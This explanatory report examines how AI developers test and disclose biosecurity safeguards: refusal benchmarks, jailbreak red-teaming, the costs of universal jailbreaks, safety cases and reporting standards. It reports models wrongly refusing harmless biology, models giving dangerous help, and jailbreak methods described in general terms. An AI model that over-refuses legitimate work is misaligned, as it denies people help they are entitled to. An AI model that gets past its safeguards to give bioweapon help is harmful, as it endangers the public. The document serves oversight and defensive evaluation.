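Even a company that guards its weights perfectly can't control what others release. The Frontier Model Forum expects the cost of reaching a given level of ability to keep falling, so other developers may eventually train equally capable models with no safeguards. The protections around today's leading models would then do little to reduce overall risk, and society would depend much more on physical barriers, such as controls on who can buy synthetic DNA.

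## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A safeguard can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one. Testers measure both kinds of error with ordinary prompts. They also try to defeat the safeguard, because a filter that stops every openly dangerous request may still miss a disguised one.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates tests of safeguards from tests of the underlying model, of a configured system, and of how much AI helps people. Each kind of test supports a different conclusion. For example, measuring how much information about dangerous viruses a model contains does not show how well it is protected.

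### Two kinds of error on BioTIER

BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio published in July 2026, measures both errors in biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains how a model should treat each of the three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts):** the most dangerous knowledge, which a model should refuse to everyone.
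- **Biomedical dual-use research of concern (149 prompts):** knowledge that a model should refuse to the public but give to verified researchers.
- **Related Biology (144 prompts):** harmless questions, some of them close to a dangerous subject, which a model should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues put each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's filter blocked it or if a panel of three smaller models found that it lacked the substance the user wanted. A useful answer with a warning therefore did not count as a refusal. The table shows some of the results from April and May 2026, with the first two sets combined.

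| Model | Dangerous or dual-use prompts wrongly allowed | Harmless prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 19.8% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | about 2% or less |
| GPT-oss 120B (OpenAI's open model) | 52.9% | about 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | about 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.4% | about 2% or less |

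Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts. Most of those refusals were among the 60 prompts deliberately chosen to be close to dangerous subjects, so an ordinary biology student would be wrongly refused less often than this. A virologist or biosecurity researcher may be wrongly refused more often.

It is tempting to combine the two errors into one score. RefusalBench, another test of refusals in biology, uses this one:

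J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses dangerous and harmless prompts equally often scores 0. Based on BioTIER's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 0.73 and Grok 4.20 at least 0.75, so Grok would rank higher even though it let through more than five times as many dangerous prompts. The formula gives a needless refusal the same weight as dangerous help. Few people would weigh them equally, so it is better to publish both rates.

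One subject, whose name Marshall and colleagues withheld, accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly allowed, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. An average above 94% had hidden an almost complete gap on this subject that most developers shared.

Strict refusals by one company also do little to stop someone who can switch to another. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. However, BioTIER doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, and the most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open ones. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat a model's score as an upper limit on the information it gives away. They tested only single, undisguised questions in English.

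Refusals are harder to get right when a model works as an agent and the danger is hidden inside a plausible project. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones, so a refusal from them was no sign that a task was hazardous. Chan and colleagues recommend testing the complete set-up of agent and tools for this kind of failure, and testing whether someone can interrupt the agent once it has gone wrong.

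### What a 98% refusal rate leaves out

In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the model's refusal rate on BioTIER as 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. Meta had concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards probably posed a high chemical and biological risk, so its decision to release the model depended on safeguards such as refusals. The result is good, and Meta deserves credit for using an outside benchmark, but the refusal rate only measures how often the model declines the benchmark's requests.

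Meta used an earlier version of BioTIER with 501 prompts, all of them in risk categories, so a system that refused every question about biology would have scored 100%. Meta did test for false refusals, but its summary gives results for general, cybersecurity and agent tasks and not for biology. Readers therefore can't tell how often the safeguards that scored 98% wrongly refuse biology students or clinicians. On the general test, Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0% of harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 2.0%.

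The number also applies only to Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, with all its protections switched on, and not to the model alone or in other products.

Refusal rates were lower on 63 text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that SecureBio had marked as ones a public model should refuse. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them, while GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%, down from about 75% on BioTIER. Many of these questions are about practical laboratory problems. They look less alarming than an open request for help with a pathogen, but the answers could be more useful to someone already trying to make one.

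Meta repeated the BioTIER test with five fixed attacks, which are disguises that testers apply in the same way to every prompt. Meta AI still refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of the prompts, depending on the attack. Under the most effective attack, about 37 of the 501 prompts got through, compared with about ten without a disguise. Meta had not yet tested its biology safeguards against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after each reply, but it planned to.

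In general tests, 44.6% of multi-turn attacks by another AI model succeeded against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also did worse than versions of those two models on *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues that pairs adversarial prompts about national security and public safety with harmless counterparts. Neither result is specific to biology, but both are reasons not to read 98% as the chance of stopping a determined person.

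A developer could also raise its score by training on the test. SecureBio forbids this, and Marshall and colleagues withheld some BioTIER prompts to detect it. There is no sign that Meta trained on the test. Still, a company that tests its own product with prompts it already holds provides weaker evidence than an outsider using prompts the company has never seen.

### Paying people to break them

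Testers usually switch the safeguards off when red-teaming a model for capability. To test the safeguards, they leave them on and try to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum uses this emphasis on getting past safeguards to distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks.

The most serious result is a universal jailbreak, a method that works repeatedly on different requests, because it could give a novice the sustained help they would probably need. Xander Davies leads a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that has worked with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to look for such methods. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team eventually got past every system it tested, although dedicated engineering had made this much harder. Safeguards are still useful because if a bypass takes a skilled team weeks instead of minutes, far fewer people can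 find one, and the company has more time to notice them trying.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore a better measure of its strength than whether it can be broken. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models under identical conditions. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

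These figures cover chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so they are not prices for biological help in particular. They also assume an unskilled attacker who relies on FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and says its result for the two strongest models does not certify that they are safe. The comparison between models is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts, because all four faced the same attacks.

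Developers also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for a defined result, such as a universal jailbreak for biology. This brings in more people, with more varied ideas, than a company could hire. But an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret unless the company reports how many people took part and how long they spent. Capable people may have tried and failed, or the reward may have been too small to attract them. Participants will also concentrate on whatever the rules reward, and may ignore a slower route that a real attacker would take.

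Hired testers can find faults in time for the company to fix them. Meta's outside red team found a handful of valid jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch but launched it knowing that some remained.

### What 300 failed attempts would prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

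(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is three divided by the number of attempts. The testers can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't rule out 1% itself. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with a chance of:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A safeguard that a patient attacker would probably defeat could still withstand 300 test attempts in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker making 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 5,800 consecutive failures.

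Real attempts are not independent, so they usually provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. Suppose the 300 attempts apply ten techniques to 30 questions each. If a technique tends to work on nearly all the questions or on none of them, the testers have effectively run only ten trials. The upper bound is then about 26%, so as many as a quarter of similar techniques might work. FAR.AI's hundreds of thousands of prompts have the same limitation, because its toolkit built them by recombining fewer basic techniques.

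An attacker's attempts are also not independent. Attackers can learn from each refusal, so the hundredth try may be much better than the first, and once a method works, they can reuse it. But a company that monitors accounts may ban them after the tenth try, and the 63% figure does not account for this.

The bound also applies only to attempts like those the testers made. If they all worked in English for an afternoon, no formula can extend the result to someone who works in another language for a month. A report of "no successful attacks" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of distinct methods tried, the hours spent, the testers' skill, and whether they could adjust their attempts based on earlier results.

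### After release

A test shows how the safeguards performed on the day it was run. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues reran BioTIER on four models they had tested only weeks earlier, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous or dual-use prompts refused, first test | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
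| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

None of these models had a new name, so a customer would have had no obvious sign that anything had changed. Gemini's improvement seems to come from a filter around the model, since almost all its refusals in July came from Google's systems and none had in May. Its answers to harmless questions hardly changed, which is encouraging evidence that a company can block more dangerous requests without blocking more ordinary biology. But later that month FAR.AI got past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300. A system that gets better at refusing plain requests won't necessarily resist disguised ones.

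Checks after release need to include repeated benchmarks, renewed attacks whenever the safeguards change, and a way for outsiders to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A researcher who fears a ban or a lawsuit may keep quiet, which leaves the flaw open to anyone else who finds it. Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, and Barton-Cooper want a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity has had for decades.

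### GovAI's proposed common standard

These problems make it difficult to compare one company's safeguards with another's, or to decide whether either company has done enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from June 2026 that has not been through formal peer review, makes seven recommendations to developers:

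1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
3. Judge whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, not once for each model.
4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as a model's biological uplift increases within a capability tier.
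5. Explain how the company reassesses and updates its judgement when new findings appear.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those researchers get looser restrictions.

Under the first two recommendations, Meta would have reported its 98% figure alongside a false-alarm rate for biology, a rate for each type of risk and the results of adaptive attacks. The second half of recommendation 2 matters because some ways of getting past a safeguard also make the model's answers worse. A bypass that yields vague or wrong instructions is less serious than one that leaves the model's ability intact.

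Recommendation 3 matters because companies increasingly sell one model with several sets of protections, as Anthropic does with its Fable and Mythos versions. A refusal rate for one version would be misleading about the other. Companies can also use the same safeguards on a more capable system. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, from June 2026, covers a configuration that reasons for longer and does better on dual-use tasks. Meta relied on the protections it had already built for Muse Spark, after checking that they still worked. A jailbreak that yielded mediocre help from the first version might yield better help from the second, so the risk could rise even if the refusal rate stayed the same. Recommendation 4 addresses models that become more dangerous in this way without crossing a new threshold.

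GovAI acknowledges that current tests focus on the model and leave out much of what surrounds it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results from all these parts into composite "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. For example, the protections around a public chat service might be enough against a novice working alone but not against a well-funded group with stolen accounts.

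The hard part is combining the assessments of individual safeguards into one level. Averaging them would be wrong, because strong account monitoring on one product can't make up for a second product that offers the same model with no monitoring. If attackers can choose between routes, the weakest route should set the level. If they must defeat several layers in turn, the layers support one another only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. GovAI presents its framework as preliminary, and a published level would need to include the results behind it to avoid becoming another single number like the 98%.

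### A safety case for biological misuse

Refusal rates, failed attacks and monitoring records are evidence, but someone has to explain why they make a release acceptable. In a safety case, a developer explains why it considers a system safe enough for a specific use and supports each step of the reasoning with evidence. Regulators and companies already use safety cases for nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how to adapt them to advanced AI. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

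The simplest argument is that a model can't do enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues use it in their own illustration, but it stops working once a developer can no longer rule out the dangerous capability. The argument then has to rest on safeguards. Using their four components, a case for a public chat model might look like this:

| Component | Sketch for biological misuse |
|---|---|
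| Scope | One model in one public product, with a specified set of tools and safeguards. The case expires if any of these changes substantially. |
| Objective | The release adds no more than a stated annual probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. |
| Arguments | The system refuses direct requests. Finding a reusable bypass takes more skill or money than most likely attackers have. Monitoring stops most of the rest before they get sustained help. The company repairs new flaws quickly. |
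| Evidence | Refusal and false-alarm rates by subject, red-team hours and results, detection rates for test accounts that imitate attackers, and records of how long repairs took. |

Putting invented numbers into the argument shows where it is weak. Say that 100 people a year try to use the model for an attack, that 10% of them find a reusable bypass, and that 20% of those avoid detection long enough to get the help they want. If that help raises each person's chance of carrying out a deadly attack by 0.1 percentage points, the added risk is:

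100 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.002 attacks a year

That is one additional attack every 500 years. In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a probability of one in ten million a year as already unacceptable for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is 20,000 times lower than this rate. Better safeguards could reduce the second and third factors, and testing can give some evidence about both. But no test of a safeguard can establish how many people would try, or how much the help would improve their chances. If either of those estimates is wrong by a factor of 100, the estimated rate of attacks will be wrong by the same factor.

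Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that they create false confidence, because good ones are very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. For biological misuse, a precise final probability would deserve little trust. The list of assumptions is more useful, because a reviewer can challenge each one separately and see which of them the decision depends on. The reviewer needs expertise and independence, and Buhl and colleagues recommend that a third party examine the case before it reaches the people who decide on release.

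## Writing the public report

After testing a model and its safeguards, a developer has to decide who may see the results. It can publish them, share them in confidence with a government body or outside experts, or keep them inside the company. Publishing lets outsiders catch mistakes and helps other developers run better tests. But some results are information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm, such as a description of a working jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists also worry about attention hazards, where a report contains no usable method but might still alert malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked.

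Companies may also withhold information because a testing method is commercially valuable or a bad result is embarrassing. Readers outside the company can't tell from a redaction why the text was removed.

### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the details of a biological test by how widely a developer should share them. It reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies, which would have to make the disclosures.

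| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, an example question, the main results and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques that testers used to strengthen the model |
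| Private | The developer and others responsible for fixing a problem, sometimes including government | Specific vulnerabilities, private test questions, and training data that improved the model's biology scores |

Suppose a company tests how well a model solves virology laboratory problems. It could publish the model's score of 60%, the experts' score of 30%, and one sample question with the name of the virus removed. It would share its full description of the imagined attacker, and of where that person would get stuck, only with trusted experts. If testers found a prompt that reliably got the model to answer questions it should refuse, the company would keep it private.

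The Forum says a developer should share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so creates no hazard. Developers apply similar caution to safeguards, but withholding information has a drawback. If a company withholds a flawed method, outsiders cannot point out the flaw, and the company may misjudge how dangerous its model is.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most clearly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum found too little consensus and put the details in the trusted tier. It suggests that developers could still publish the general approach, such as whether the model had software tools, or how many hours they spent on it.

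### When the result changes the tier

Eight of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list can belong in different tiers depending on what the test found. Naming the tested model is normally good practice, but the Forum advises against it if the result reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit to increase biological risk significantly. Even then, the Forum leans towards naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts could help to fix the problem.

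Information can also become safer to share. The Forum would allow wider disclosure of a vulnerability once the developer has repaired it, or after a fixed period such as 12 months. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example, in which an early version of OpenAI's model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. Earlier models had refused all such requests under the same conditions. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio disclosed the problem publicly on 2 December.

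By then the finding was of little use to an attacker, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. It was still worth publishing because it showed that one layer of protection had almost disappeared between two models and that an outside tester had noticed this before launch.

If a company decides what to publish after seeing the result, and names the model only when the news is good, readers will learn to treat a missing name as bad news. The omission then reveals part of what the company wanted to protect. The company could avoid this by withholding the same details every time, but it would then hide many harmless ones. Sharing the full result with an independent body is better, because that body can check it even if the public report is brief.

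Some experts want developers to publish more detail when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which the Forum calls an inability claim. Such a claim rests on tests that found nothing alarming, so the details are less likely to help an attacker. Outsiders also need those details to check the claim, and a mistaken claim could lead a company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. When a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

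This argument now applies mainly to the higher thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their leading models can't help novices, but OpenAI places Astra below its Critical level for biology, and Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Both companies are therefore claiming that their model lacks a capability, and the tests behind those claims should be reported most fully. But those tests involve expert users and novel weapons, where a careless detail could do the most damage.

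### STREAM's 28 criteria

The Forum's tiers help a developer decide what is safe to publish, but not how much detail a useful report needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", has 28 criteria in six groups.

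| Group | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability that the test concerns, and which scores would be reassuring or alarming |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, and which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, and how uncertain it is |
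| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, and how the testers recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it |

For each criterion, STREAM gives half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for meeting a stricter requirement. To illustrate the criterion on what a score can prove, McCaslin and colleagues invent a developer that declares in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has this ability, and would lead to further tests. Because of this commitment, the developer can't change the threshold after seeing the result.

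When required details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM gives credit for an attestation. The developer shares the details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, says so in the model report, and includes the body's statement of what it reviewed and found. The statement gives readers a reason to trust a low score if it confirms that the testers gave the model the tools and time that a skilled attacker would, but not if it confirms only that the body received a description of the elicitation.

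Attestation also lets an outsider check whether a passage missing from the report was dangerous or only embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues warn against letting a company alone decide what to leave out, citing the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

Blacking out a few words is often enough to make an example question safe to publish. McCaslin and colleagues print one with the pathogen, genetic details and laboratory steps removed. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, roughly how long a good answer would be, and that the question is close to average difficulty for the test.

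STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test. It also counts only what appears in the model report. If a company leaves out the experts' score on a public benchmark, it gets no credit, even if readers could look the score up elsewhere. This is strict, but most readers won't search a dozen papers to understand one result.

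### How three reports from 2025 compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finishing. The companies had written the reports before STREAM came out, so the results reflect what they chose to include without it.

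Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, and the comparison counts 23 in total. Sixteen of these were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of the 16 were each met in full by at least one. No report met the remaining seven criteria, even partly.

No company came close to combining the best practice of all three. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its open-ended version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions, and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies often left out different things, so each could have improved its report considerably by copying the others. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic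 gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become worryingly good. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. They acknowledge that one of these comparisons favours Gemini, because it took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did.

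The same choice of format affected OpenAI's report. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI had asked its models to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends the harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. The two formats gave different impressions of OpenAI's progress:

| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
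| Choose all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

o3 seemed to know no more practical virology than the older o1 when tested in the easier format, but it scored nine percentage points higher in the harder one, an improvement of about a quarter. The easier format was probably saturated. OpenAI did not conceal this, since it stated which format it had used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But readers of OpenAI's report could not have known how much the format mattered, and might have concluded that progress had stalled.

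None of the companies provided example questions. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, including steps in turning an agent into a weapon. Readers could not tell whether Claude had to recall facts, plan a project or explain a procedure in detail, which would pose very different levels of danger. The company could publish one question with its sensitive parts blacked out. Companies may fear that a published question will end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, but one question out of 33 would do little damage.

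None of the reports fully described how the company elicited the model's capabilities, or gave specific results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. But they still want each company to publish in advance a set of results that would suggest a higher risk than it expects, even if the company later changes its mind about what they mean.

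A year later this was still a problem. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether 15 days is close to it.

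The reports Reed and colleagues chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They also thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and three reports from one spring are a poor guide to current practice.

### What a report on safeguards would contain

Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks of what a model can do. It is not designed for red-teaming or trials with people, and it does not cover safeguards. A company could therefore satisfy all the applicable criteria without explaining how it prevents misuse of the abilities it has measured. This gap is serious because developers now justify releases mainly by their safeguards.

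No equally detailed standard exists for safeguards, but earlier proposals cover most of what a report should say about them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists biosecurity information that a developer could report, including decisions about which biological data to leave out of training, measures against jailbreaks, identity checks, restrictions on access, and plans for responding to misuse. Under its proposal, developers would share this information with governments, other developers and independent experts, but would give a full list of the biological training data only to governments. GovAI's recommendations add the numbers that a public reader would need, including false-alarm rates and a standard measure of robustness.

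*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that can help a developer decide which of these items are safe to publish. The paper is about models that companies use for their own research, but its reasoning also applies to biology. General methods for shaping a model's behaviour, such as training it on written principles, seldom reveal a particular weakness, but details of a specific monitor or classifier could help someone evade it. The paper recommends publishing the general methods and a high-level or redacted account of the safeguards, and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

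Applied to biological safeguards, these principles suggest the following division.

| Subject | Safe to publish in most cases | Share in confidence or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The product and model version, and which safeguards were active | Security details that would help someone steal the model |
| Training data | Broad kinds of material that the developer removed | The removed material itself, and lists that would help someone find it |
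| Refusals | Rates for dangerous, dual-use and harmless requests | The prompts, and the names of weakly protected subjects |
| Classifiers | Their purpose, detection rate and false-alarm rate | The exact rules and cut-off points |
| Red-teaming | The testers' number, skill and hours, how many distinct methods they tried, and the overall result | Any bypass that still works |
| Account monitoring | The actions a company may take, and how quickly it reviews cases | The signals that prompt a review |
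| Trusted access | Who is eligible, which restrictions the company relaxes, and what oversight remains | Customers' identities and details of investigations |
| After release | Changes in refusal rates, and the time taken to repair flaws | Flaws that the company has not yet repaired |

Most of the useful numbers are in the middle column. An attacker gains little from learning that a safeguard withstood 200 hours of attempts to break it, but would gain a great deal from details of its design. A false-alarm rate is even safer to publish, since it only measures how often the safeguard blocks legitimate users.

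Whether to publish refusal rates by subject is a harder decision. Readers need them because an average can hide a weak subject, but a table naming each subject would direct attackers to the weakest one. Marshall and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for BioTIER when they published how much one subject contributed to the failures but withheld its name. A company could likewise publish its lowest refusal rate for any subject and give the subject's name to an outside body, which would confirm that the company had fixed the problem.

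Some test results are hazardous to publish only if a company's safeguards are weak. The company can safely report that testers found no reusable bypass, but it shouldn't describe one that they did find. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be reluctant to disclose tests that show weak safeguards, and that confidentiality only partly solves this because a regulator may also think less of the company. They argue that finding a weakness early is worth the discomfort. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, which he could not have done from a public summary.

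A safeguards report should also give the rate of harmless requests blocked alongside the rate of harmful requests missed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. Readers need a measured rate for the claim about robustness as much as for the drop in blocks.

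### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much of this combined list a leading company now covers. The table first applies STREAM's six groups to the biological tests, then addresses the safeguards.

| Part of the list | What OpenAI published | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The obstacles it expects attackers to face, and a mark for each test | How many marks a model must pass, since OpenAI treats them as indications |
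| Test construction | The number and origin of the questions | What the questions are like in two of the four tests for High, which use unpublished material |
| Elicitation | The reasoning effort, and some results from a version trained without refusals | How much extra training or better software would raise the scores |
| Performance | Scores that count refusals as wrong, and scores that count them as right | The model's real ability where the two are far apart |
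| Baseline | Experts' scores | How far to trust marks based on as few as 12 people |
| Interpretation | High as a precaution, and below Critical | How firm the second conclusion is, since three of the four marks for Critical are provisional |
| Refusals | Scores for severe, dual-use and harmless requests | Whether an average hides a weak subject |
| Other safeguards | A description of the classifiers, account checks and trusted access | How often an attacker would get past all of them, which a description can't establish |
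| After release | A correction to one outside test score | Whether the safeguards still work as well as they did at launch |

This is far more than OpenAI published about o3. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, and they encouraged the company to share them more publicly. The card for Astra includes such thresholds for the tests of both High and Critical, so readers can judge how close Astra came to each one. The card still lacks a rule for combining them. Astra passed two of the four thresholds for High if refusals count as wrong and three if they count as right, and the final classification was a matter of judgement.

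The two ways of counting refusals gave the most different scores on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's two scores fell on either side of the 80% mark, so readers could not tell from the card alone whether the model had passed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) later narrowed the range. It covers the restricted biology model, which has the same weights as Astra. As Infobae reports, OpenAI gave this model no additional training, but it refused far fewer of the questions.

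| Version of the same model | Refused | Score if refusals are wrong | Score if refusals are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Since the weights are identical, the underlying ability is probably between 78.3% and 85.0%. That range is about seven percentage points wide, down from about 27, though it still includes the 80% mark. STREAM calls for results under alternative test conditions for this reason, and OpenAI could have helped readers in the same way in September by publishing a score for a version that seldom refuses.

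The card also contained a misleading comparison. OpenAI included a score of 61.6% for Astra on SecureBio's World-Class Bio test, but Astra had been able to search the web during the test, while the models in the comparison had not. On 30 October OpenAI lowered the score to 59.2%, which puts Astra 8.4 points behind its predecessor instead of 6.0. The change is small and doesn't affect the classification, but STREAM's elicitation criteria should catch this kind of mistake, because anyone filling in the test conditions for each model would see that they differed.

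OpenAI also tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, with fixed attacks and over several turns of conversation. It reports those tests in the card's general robustness section, but a general jailbreak rate is a poor substitute for a biological one because OpenAI protects biology with classifiers that don't apply to every subject.

OpenAI's report on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has 16 pages on biological capabilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of several new tests. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI explains what the test measures and where the material came from, and calls the test exploratory. The label matters because STREAM requires developers to say when a test is not central to their safety assessment. OpenAI also disclosed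 a problem with its safeguards, saying it had adjusted refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

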